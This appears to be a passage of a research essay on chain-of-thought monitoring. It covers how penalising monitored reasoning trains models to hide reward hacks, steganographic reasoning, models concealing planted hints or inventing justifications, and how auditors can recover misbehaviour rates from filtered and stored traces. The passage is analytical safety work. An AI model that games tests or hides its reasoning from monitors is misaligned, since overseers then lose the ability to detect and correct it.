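The researchers also used the same monitor, GPT-4o, to filter finished attempts, which leaves the model unchanged. The system generated up to 32 attempts at a task, stopping when the monitor accepted one. Midway through training, the unpenalised model often produced no attempt that the monitor accepted, so a developer would at least know that something was wrong. The penalised model always produced one, but from about a quarter of the way through training, a fast-growing share of its accepted attempts were cheats, while the unpenalised model's share stayed low. The monitor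 was therefore still useful for rejecting the work of a model that had not been trained against it.

### Why the penalty favours hiding

Outcome supervision scores only the result, so it doesn't penalise a model for reasoning candidly. If a model writes that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, a hack becomes a more natural continuation than a real fix. When the hack succeeds, training reinforces the thought along with the action. OpenAI compares a chain of thought trained this way to a private space in which the model isn't punished for "thought crimes". Korbak and colleagues contrast it with the reasoning an ordinary chat model writes when a user asks it to think aloud, which is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output.

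Once the developer adds a penalty, the model can avoid it by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning that it cheats. If the task is hard, a model that stops cheating loses most of its reward for passing the tests, while one that only stops mentioning it keeps the whole reward. The model can learn to hide its cheating without any plan to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common.

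To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard bug. It cheats openly in 60, cheats without saying so in 5, and works honestly in 35, of which 7 succeed. Assume that the monitor catches every open cheat, misses every silent one, and raises no false alarms. Many reinforcement learning methods make an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for the same task.

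| Kind of attempt | Number | Average reward relative to the group, tests only | Average reward relative to the group, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cheating | 60 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| Silent cheating | 5 | +0.28 | +0.88 |
| Honest work | 35 | −0.52 | +0.08 |

When only the tests count, 72 attempts earn the reward, and open and silent cheating do equally well. With the penalty, only 12 earn it. Honest work scores slightly above average, but silent cheating scores eleven times as far above it. The early results look good because open cheating falls, honest work increases and silent cheating is still rare. As silent cheating spreads, it raises the average. Once the average passes 0.20, honest attempts score below it, unless the model has become better at fixing the bug by then.

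This matches the order of events in the experiment. It also shows that a monitor's overall recall is a poor guide to whether a developer can safely train against it. A monitor might catch 95% of hacks before training because the model states most of them in its reasoning, but training then favours the 5% that the monitor misses. Showing the monitor the model's actions as well would remove some of the advantage of leaving a hack out of the reasoning, but only for hacks that the monitor can recognise from the actions.

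### How easily models can leave a plan out

Editing a test takes little planning, so a model can do it without writing the plan down, but forging a data library without written reasoning would be harder. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to. A penalty can more easily suppress the written reasoning in the second kind. Baker and colleagues accept that complex hacks may be much harder to hide, but they expect more capable models to manage more of them without readable reasoning. Even necessary reasoning may not stay readable. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that penalties can teach models to encode the forbidden content and continue reasoning with it.

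*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same pattern in a much smaller model, with seven billion parameters. The researchers gave the model short programming problems, each with two visible tests and one hidden test, and only the visible tests counted towards the task reward. When they added a monitor's penalty to the reward, hacking fell for about 400 of the 1,500 training steps, then returned with reasoning that fooled the monitor. They had first trained the model on a few examples of test-hacking, so the result shows how a model learns to hide a hack it already knows, not how readily it would discover one. In two other settings, some hiding appeared without any penalty, and the penalty made it worse.

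The same researchers found a way to prevent much of the hiding. They added a reward that depends on how closely the output is tied to the reasoning before it:

extra reward ∝ log p(output | its own chain of thought) − log [average of p(output | each chain of thought in the group)]

The group consists of the chains of thought from 16 attempts at the same problem. Suppose a hacked program has a probability of 0.60 given its own chain of thought and an average probability of 0.15 given the chains in the group. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model writes reasoning that would fit any of the programs equally well, the two probabilities are the same and the model earns nothing extra. With this term added, the model gradually stopped hacking in the programming task, even though the monitor was still part of the reward. In a task of translating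 mathematical statements into a formal language, hacking became less common but did not disappear.

So a penalty doesn't always lead to hiding, and a developer who wants to grade reasoning may be able to add a reward that counteracts the pressure to hide. *Monitorability Is Trainable* attributes similar gains to a closer link between the chain of thought and the final action, and finds that longer text does not explain them. But this kind of reward also changes what models write. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, up from 4%. Deliberate attempts to game the reward stayed rare, rising from 0.1% to 0.9%.

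### The policy of not grading chains of thought

Based on the original experiment, OpenAI recommended that developers refrain from strong direct supervision of their frontier models' chains of thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, where he argues that developers should train on a model's output but never on whatever people use to detect its misbehaviour.

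A company that follows the policy bases the reward on the answer or the result and hides the chain of thought from the grader. A monitor may still read the chain of thought, but it sends its verdict to people, who can investigate the model or fix the task. If users want to see the reasoning, a separate model can write them a summary.

Keeping monitoring separate from training is difficult. A developer may grade chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened more than once at Anthropic. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that rewarding answers alone can have a similar effect. Fixing only the bugs that a monitor finds also creates a weaker pressure, which may gradually favour hacks that the monitor cannot detect. Baker and colleagues acknowledge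 that they used their monitor in this way, though they had found no evidence of harm.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning text stays useful to overseers when training does not penalise it. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs in 2025 and found that it rose in the early steps and did not materially decline afterwards. Two runs is a small sample, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could turn out differently.

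Not penalising bad steps has a drawback, which Baker and colleagues call a *monitorability tax*. In their experiment, mild pressure on the model's reasoning made it more capable without making it cheat more, and developers who avoid such pressure give up that gain. A developer with a reliable count of cheating could stop training just before the model began to hide it, but Baker and colleagues had such a count only because they had designed the tasks around a known hack. Developers may also have to forgo length penalties, which would make models cheaper to run but could push reasoning out of the text.

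OpenAI later measured one form of this tax by comparing large models that reasoned briefly with smaller models that reasoned for longer. A smaller model could reach nearly the same capability and be far easier to monitor, but it used more computing power to answer. The comparison used only one training run for each model size. It also measured the extra computing power needed for longer reasoning, which may be quite different from what developers lose by not penalising bad steps.

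Korbak and colleagues concede that a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out more effective safety methods. Their case against grading would therefore weaken if somebody showed that a particular form of process supervision made models much safer.

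### Does the argument apply to ordinary errors?

Supporters of step checking can object that the argument so far concerns intentions, whereas a process reward model mostly penalises faulty arithmetic and logic, which training gives a model no incentive to keep. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54. If it learns to multiply correctly, it avoids the penalty and also gets more answers right. If it only stops writing the multiplication down, it can no longer use that step as working memory and will probably get more answers wrong. Here the reward for the answer and the penalty for the step both favour a real correction.

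I think this objection is largely right for errors that spoil the answer.

It also has some experimental support. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a rule-based gate had allowed or blocked an action. The gate had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts decided each case. When they rewarded the model for citing those facts, the accuracy of its stated reasons rose from 0.731 to 0.871 on gates it had not seen in training.

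The result depended on the checker. Another version checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it missed irrelevant additions. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. This checker gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The experiment tested explanations of a gate's decisions, so it cannot show whether similar training would make a chain of thought a better record of the model's own reasoning.

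Checkers for ordinary reasoning are not exact. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, partly because even failed solutions contain many correct steps, so the checkers' training data has too few errors. Training on step scores can therefore produce a weaker model. In *VeriGate*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on step scores alone solved 31% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 71% for one trained on final answers. With seven billion parameters the two methods were almost level, at 92.0% and 92.3%, so the damage may depend heavily on the size of the model. Using step scores only when every attempt at a problem had failed gave better results.

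With ordinary errors, the main danger is that a model learns to make mistakes that look sound to the checker. *VeriGate* used two checkers to score a model trained on step scores on a set of hard problems. The checker used in training gave it an average of 0.51, and an independent checker gave it 0.03. An overseer whose monitor shares the training checker's blind spots would miss these mistakes, but a different monitor might catch them.

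The objection is weaker when a bad step still leads to the right answer. In the face-mask problem, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12. A penalty on that line might teach the model to reason properly, or it might teach it to use the same shortcut and write a tidier derivation. Either way, the model would keep the reward for the answer, as it would if it cheated silently. Uesato and colleagues found far fewer correct answers with bad steps in a system that used step rewards, but their raters could judge only the written steps.

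That limitation hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check the derivation without knowing what happened inside the model. It matters more when the overseer needs to know the model's real reason. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that considers Sally better qualified than Tim but recommends Tim because it does not want to hire women. A checker that rewards respectable arguments could lead the model to give one for Tim without changing its recommendation.

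Korbak and colleagues warn that several forms of supervision, including rewards for "valid reasoning steps", might make a chain of thought less faithful, and they cite the experiment by Baker and colleagues in support. But that experiment penalised only signs of cheating on tests. It supports the warning where a model can keep its reward without correcting the bad step, but is much weaker evidence about errors that make its answer wrong. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest applying process supervision to only part of the chain of thought, though they did not test this. A developer could then grade a calculation but not the planning around it, provided the two can be separated reliably.

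## The case for keeping a full record behind a filtered answer

A developer can leave the chain of thought ungraded and still deliver clean answers by having a checker reject bad attempts. The developer can then store the rejected attempts for overseers. On this view, clean answers hinder oversight only if users and overseers have to see the same record.

### Why developers hide the raw trace

OpenAI took roughly this approach in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the rationale. The company hoped to monitor the model's chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. To keep the chain of thought informative, OpenAI ruled out training "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto it. Without that training, the text may include things a company doesn't want its customers to see, so OpenAI hid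 it and showed a model-written summary.

This commitment still allowed OpenAI to shape the chain of thought. The company taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and used reinforcement learning to refine the model's reasoning strategies.

OpenAI named user experience and competitive advantage as further reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that rivals could otherwise train their own models on the reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept this worry as legitimate and add that a chain of thought sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. The reasoning can also be hard to read. When OpenAI reported on one case of agent misconduct, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning,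 presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

These are mostly reasons for keeping raw traces from the public. An auditor bound by confidentiality is unlikely to train a rival model on them, and an investigator can cope with offensive or garbled text. So a developer can accept all of these reasons and still owe overseers the original traces.

Users can also be overseers, though. Willison objected to the hidden reasoning as a developer who builds software on language models. A company that sells a medical records tool built on o1 is OpenAI's customer, but if the tool gives a doctor a wrong dose, the company is also responsible for finding out why. If it has only the summary written for users, it has to investigate without the full reasoning.

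### How a filter misleads an auditor

OpenAI got its best result for o1 on a school mathematics competition by using best-of-N selection from 1,000 attempts per problem, which raised the model's average score from 74% to 93%. Anyone who sees only the chosen attempt misses the 999 that the filter discarded, which are far better evidence of how the model usually behaves.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a coding agent makes 1,000 attempts at various tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them, for instance by rigging a test. A checker reads each attempt before delivery, catches 95 of the 100, and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 honest attempts.

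| | Attempts | Rejected | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Honest | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

Filtering helps users, who receive 5 misbehaving attempts in 860, or about 0.6%, compared with 10% before filtering. But an auditor who reads all 860 delivered traces without error will also arrive at 0.6%, which is accurate for the filtered product but far too low for the model itself. That figure would mislead a developer who planned to use the same model elsewhere without the checker, or to let it act on live systems, where an attempt can do damage before anything rejects it.

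The auditor can recover the true rate from the number of rejections, without reading a single rejected trace. Call the rate of misbehaviour *m*, the share of misbehaving attempts that the checker catches *c*, and the share of honest attempts that it wrongly rejects *f*. Then:

share rejected = m × c + (1 − m) × f

m = (share rejected − f) / (c − f) = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10

If chance were the only source of error, 1,000 attempts would usually give an estimate between 7.6% and 12.4%, which is close enough to show that the model has a problem.

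The method's accuracy depends on the error rates the auditor puts into it. The same 140 rejections imply that the model misbehaves 12.9% of the time if the auditor assumes the checker wrongly rejects 2% of honest attempts, but only 4.7% of the time if the auditor assumes it wrongly rejects 10%. To measure these rates, someone has to judge a sample of rejected and delivered attempts without relying on the checker, so the developer must have kept some of both.

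A bare count is also useless for rare behaviour. If the agent misbehaved once in 1,000 attempts, the checker would reject about 51 of them, compared with 50 if it never misbehaved. That difference is too small to detect, but an auditor with the rejected traces could read all 51 and would probably find the case. The auditor could also see what kind of misbehaviour occurred, which matters because 95 rigged tests call for a different response from 94 rigged tests and one attempt to switch off a monitor.

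Developers need to count attempts rather than tasks. Many systems try again after a rejection, so 1,000 users may all receive accepted answers. At the rates above, the checker would have rejected about 163 attempts before accepting those answers, and a log with one line per task would omit them.

### What a usable record contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for such records. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes that may lead from a pilot's slip to the airline's management. For an AI agent, investigators would start with errors in its observation, understanding, decisions or actions, then examine its circumstances, such as a faulty tool or a malicious web page, and finally its design and training. To test these explanations, they need activity logs, documentation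 of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

A filter adds to this list because the checker is part of the system and may have failed too. The table covers both needs and uses the agent that repaired the day-counting program as an example where it fits.

| What the developer keeps | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Rejected branches and attempts | The agent considered special-casing the two dates |
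| Scores, with the checker's version and cut-off | Whether a branch narrowly failed, and whether a newer checker would accept it |
| Reasons for rejection | Whether the checker objected to a wrong diagnosis or to cheating |
| Tool calls and their full results | Which tests failed and what the error messages contained |
| The text the agent had before it at each step, including parts it later compacted | What the agent knew when it acted |
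| Timestamps | The order of events, and whether a warning came before the harm |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software | Whether somebody can run the same step again |

Differences between tool results and the text the agent sees can explain a failure, even though the two may look like duplicates. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it doesn't pass on all the error messages. With only the chain of thought, an investigator might conclude that the agent ignored a message it never received. In another of their examples, a customer support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up the order history, and the advice alone doesn't show that a tool failed.

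The timestamps matter because monitoring often happens after the event. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes an internal monitor, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads all chains of thought, tool calls and outputs. It covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but it reviews each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, when the agent may already have finished its task. It passes only problematic sessions to human reviewers, so they also see a filtered record and need the stored records of the other sessions to find out what the monitor misses.

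The system should also keep the record when somebody turns the filter off. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a case from one of Anthropic's risk reports. A setting meant for internal testing stopped a safety classifier from blocking dangerous requests and from logging what it would have flagged. The affected system involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could later scan them with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and have people check 62 that the scan marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that gave attackers usable help.

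This is good evidence for keeping raw material, although it concerns ordinary conversations rather than chains of thought. A classifier's log preserves only its verdicts, while someone can re-examine a stored conversation with a better tool. The scan's results are only partly reassuring, because people checked only what it had flagged.

*Loss of Oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute's report, recommends a standard that Taylor, its lead author, summarises as logs "sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning model behaviours". This is demanding because investigators must be able to reproduce a behaviour, not just read about it. With the exact context and the same version of the model, they could restart the agent just before it rigged a test, run it 100 times and count how often it rigged the test again. If it did so 60 times, they would know the first case was not a fluke, which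 they could not tell from a single transcript.

The report draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, as well as published research and its own analysis. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Its central finding, that the conditions current methods depend on are probably eroding, is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The experts disagreed on many points, including whether watching actions alone will be enough to prevent harm. Taylor's main complaint about logging is that it is neglected, and Taylor lists it with incident response and reproducibility among the areas that more safety researchers should take up.

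### What a summary leaves out

Giving overseers a good summary would take fewer resources and be safer than giving them the full record. Direct measurements of what such summaries omit are hard to find, so the case against them rests mostly on what overseers need to do with the text. OpenAI admits that compaction can drop the details of why a fix failed, which is some evidence, but agents write those summaries for their own use.

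Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a company's monitorability scores without the traces themselves. To test for reasoning hidden in the exact wording of a chain of thought, researchers paraphrase the chain, let the model continue from the paraphrase, and see whether it does worse. They cannot run this test on a summary, which has already replaced the original wording. Another test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model discloses using it in its chain of thought. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have concealed it, or the summariser may have cut it as unimportant.

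If a model's reasoning drifts away from ordinary English, a fluent summary will also hide that drift, and a readability score for the summary will mostly measure how clearly the summariser writes. OpenAI avoids this by printing interpretations beside the original text, so a reader can use the interpretation as a guide and check it against the original wherever the exact wording matters.

A summary also leaves things out, and its writer has to decide what matters before anyone knows what an investigation will be about. In the day-counting example, a fair summary would mention the corrected leap-year rule and skip the idea of special-casing two dates. If the same agent rigged a test a month later, investigators would especially want to see that discarded idea.

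### Who can read the record now

Some outsiders already read raw chains of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

Two larger programmes followed in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can require them to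 redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR, the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can spend six weeks from early December reading raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce warns that this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

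METR's part of the programme comes closest to covering the rejected material. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will be able to sample the model at different stages of training, the model's attempts at training tasks, and the records of the company's misalignment monitors. The attempts include those that scored badly, which users would never see.

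Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's. It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the November terms fall short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the same. Apollo Research accepted narrower terms for its own pilot, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

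Assessors who can read the traces still face limits on what they can publish from them. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its unredacted findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

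Both evaluators are allowed to say publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a finding of no misconduct from a finding that OpenAI withheld part of the evidence.

### Disclosure and legal duties

Most people will never see a trace, so Davies and Bearman propose that companies publish a few figures regularly, for instance with each new model. Companies would report how readable and faithful the chain of thought is, what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much better the monitor performs when it reads the chain of thought as well as the actions. Governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders would get the raw traces and the relevant details of the model's design so they could check the figures.

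Davies and Bearman then compared the proposal with what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They judged that all three reported fully on the monitor's gain and only partially on everything else, including outside access. The companies' figures are hard to compare because their methods differ. In January, the Frontier Model Forum had recommended that developers report standardised monitorability results once suitable tests exist, so the industry at least agrees on the general idea.

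The proposed figures would provide only some of the inputs to the rejection calculation. An outsider could work out a monitor's catch rate, *c*, from the share of harmful behaviour that gets past it, at least in test scenarios. They would still need the rate of false alarms and the number of rejected attempts, and a company could publish everything on the list without revealing either. This is a gap in the proposal, because both are easy to report and neither exposes reasoning that a rival could copy.

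Current law does little to require such records. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most such uses. Their narrow scope is a bigger limitation than the delay, because they do not mention chains of thought or rejected attempts, and a developer's internal coding agent would generally fall outside the high-risk class. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a report needs only a short description, not the underlying traces.

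Ezell and colleagues noticed a similar gap in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The draft called for analyzing the root causes of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described what information the analysis should use. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic cites alongside its own commitments, is a set of pledges to work with outside auditors or evaluators. So for now, it is mostly up to the developer whether a full record exists and who may read it.

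### Storage, privacy and consent

Keeping every rejected attempt takes a lot of storage. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text, a system that makes 1,000 attempts per question, as OpenAI's did in its mathematics test, produces 40 megabytes per answer. At a million questions a day, that is 40 terabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for the chosen attempts alone. Few products sample this heavily, and a developer doesn't have to keep everything. It could store the score and verdict for every attempt, and the full text only for attempts that the checker marks as serious and for a random sample of both rejected and delivered attempts. This would preserve the rejection count and let an auditor estimate the checker's error rates, but it would lose most of the rare cases that the checker missed.

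Privacy is a harder problem. An agent's trace can contain a customer's emails, passwords and medical history, so a store of raw traces would attract thieves. Anthropic could check those 133 million conversations only because it had kept what people wrote in them. Ezell and colleagues sensibly suggest that the developer send the authorities a short incident report, keep the sensitive records itself, and give them to investigators on request. This limits how many people see the data, but storing it is still a risk.

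Under voluntary arrangements, the developer can also refuse the request. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this a month before the METR team moved in. A right to publish without a veto answers part of the objection, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

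In December, Anthropic told a committee of the British House of Commons that it could not provide the unredacted version of a METR report on the company's use of AI in its own research. The committee had asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee had to trust METR, which had seen the evidence only because Anthropic allowed it to. Rules that gave a regulator a right to the records would let it check the evidence without relying on METR or needing Anthropic's permission, at some risk to the secrets that Anthropic wants to protect.

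### A complete log of an incomplete text

Even a right of access cannot recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier calculation still misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 attempts, but training has taught it to leave its plans out of the chain of thought. The checker, which reads only that text, now rejects misbehaving attempts no more often than honest ones. It rejects 5 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, or 50 in total. An auditor who still believes that the checker catches 95% gets:

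m = (0.05 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0

The developer has kept every attempt, score and timestamp, yet the estimate is zero even though 95 of the 950 delivered attempts contain misbehavior. The rate for users is back to 10%. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed in this way, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

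The auditor could discover the mistake by measuring the catch rate again using evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as the agent's edits to the tests. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and to make sure these are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources they do train against.

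## The case that reasoning traces are weak evidence anyway

Sceptics argue that a model's chain of thought was never a dependable account of how it reached its answer, even when no training pressure had led the model to leave things out. If they are right, a developer who deletes bad steps loses little evidence, because overseers had no good reason to trust those steps.

### Text that helps without explaining

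Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should stop calling the text a model produces before its answer "thinking". Models learn to write from human text, so this text resembles human reasoning whether or not it describes what the network computes. A line such as "wait, that's wrong" may just be a phrase that tends to come before a better answer.

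Kambhampati's group tested the idea by training small models to solve mazes. Each training example included a record of a search algorithm's steps, followed by the solution. The trained models sometimes found a correct path after writing out an invalid search. The group also trained models on examples that paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. These models did about as well, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The text evidently helped in a way that didn't depend on its meaning.

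*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports a similar result for a leading model. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics problems when told to answer immediately, with no written working. When the researchers inserted the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem, its score rose by about 12 percentage points. The list contains no reasoning about the problem, but it seems to let the network do more computation before it answers. The numbers made little difference on most of the other tasks the researchers tried, and lowered the score on one.

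These results show that text can be useful to a model without describing what the model is doing. They are weaker evidence about the traces that overseers read, because the maze models imitated a fixed format that nobody was searching for motives. If a coding agent writes "Let's hack" and then edits the test, the words are a useful warning whether or not they caused the edit.

The sceptics have a stronger case against people who treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. A doctor who reads sensible reasoning for a diagnosis may reasonably assume that the model relied on the symptoms it lists, but the hint experiments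 show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

To find out whether a chain of thought omits something, a researcher has to know what influenced the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted the influence themselves, in experiments on ordinary language models that they asked to think step by step. In one version, they showed a model several example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The model became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and it justified the choice with plausible reasoning that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

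In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt. In one published example, Claude answered D without the hint and C with it, so the hint presumably changed its answer.

Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. One neutral hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another put it in fake metadata. In a more troubling kind, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, given the answer, and left to decide whether to use it. The table shows how often each model's chain of thought mentioned a hint that the model had used.

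| Kind of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all kinds | 25% | 39% |
| The kind that included unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

R1 was less likely to acknowledge using the troubling hints than hints in general, while Claude was more likely to. So the experiment doesn't support the simple explanation that models conceal whatever would look bad. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions either, because the chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it.

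Chen and colleagues used outcome supervision to train a model on difficult mathematics and programming tasks, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning and so disclose more in it. At first the rate of disclosure rose, by 63% relative to its starting level on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second. So even if leaving chains of thought ungraded preserves what a model already discloses, it doesn't get the model to disclose the rest.

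In a separate experiment on reward hacking, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test settings it admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. It often invented a justification instead. For example, if the question is which of four things increases cancer risk and the hint points to "fish", the model might write at length about why fish is the right answer.

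By contrast, Baker and colleagues' monitor caught 95% of instances of two common coding hacks with the help of the chain of thought. One likely reason is that an agent has to plan how to get round a test suite, whereas a model can copy a hinted letter without planning. But the problem isn't limited to quizzes, since AISI reported in 2026 that models that cheated in its evaluations often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought.

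### When a model needs to write things down

Defenders of traces reply that the hint experiments tested what is easiest for a model to leave out. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that noticing a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it in a single pass, without writing anything. The commenter hoped that traces would reveal longer and more difficult reasoning, such as working out how to behave during training to avoid being modified. Anthropic agrees that its tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasons on harder ones.

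Anthropic also found that the models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder. This only seems to contradict the previous point, because copying a hinted answer takes the same effort however hard the question is.

METR tested the reply more directly by varying how hard the clue was to use. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, then checked whether an automated monitor could tell that they had used it. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's story about itself. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper needs to write down the partial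 products, so the page shows what they calculated, though it may not show why they wanted the answer.

Incomplete reasoning traces can still help a monitor a lot. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that access to reasoning traces raised the share of misbehaviour that monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points when the agent was GPT-5. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning and partly because monitors already caught it very often without them. In one of the tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra was the monitor. It caught 54% of sabotage from the agents' actions alone and 99% when it could also read their chains of thought, at a threshold that allowed about 1.5% false alarms.

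The scratchpad argument has a gap, because a model that must write something down need not write anything incriminating. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares such a model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read their notebook but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. A coding agent that intends to rig a test might need to work out which values the test compares, and its notes would look just like honest debugging. In METR's experiment, by contrast, the reasoning that a model needed to write down also revealed what it was doing. The scratchpad argument is therefore strongest when the misconduct itself takes difficult reasoning.

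### Harder problems without written steps

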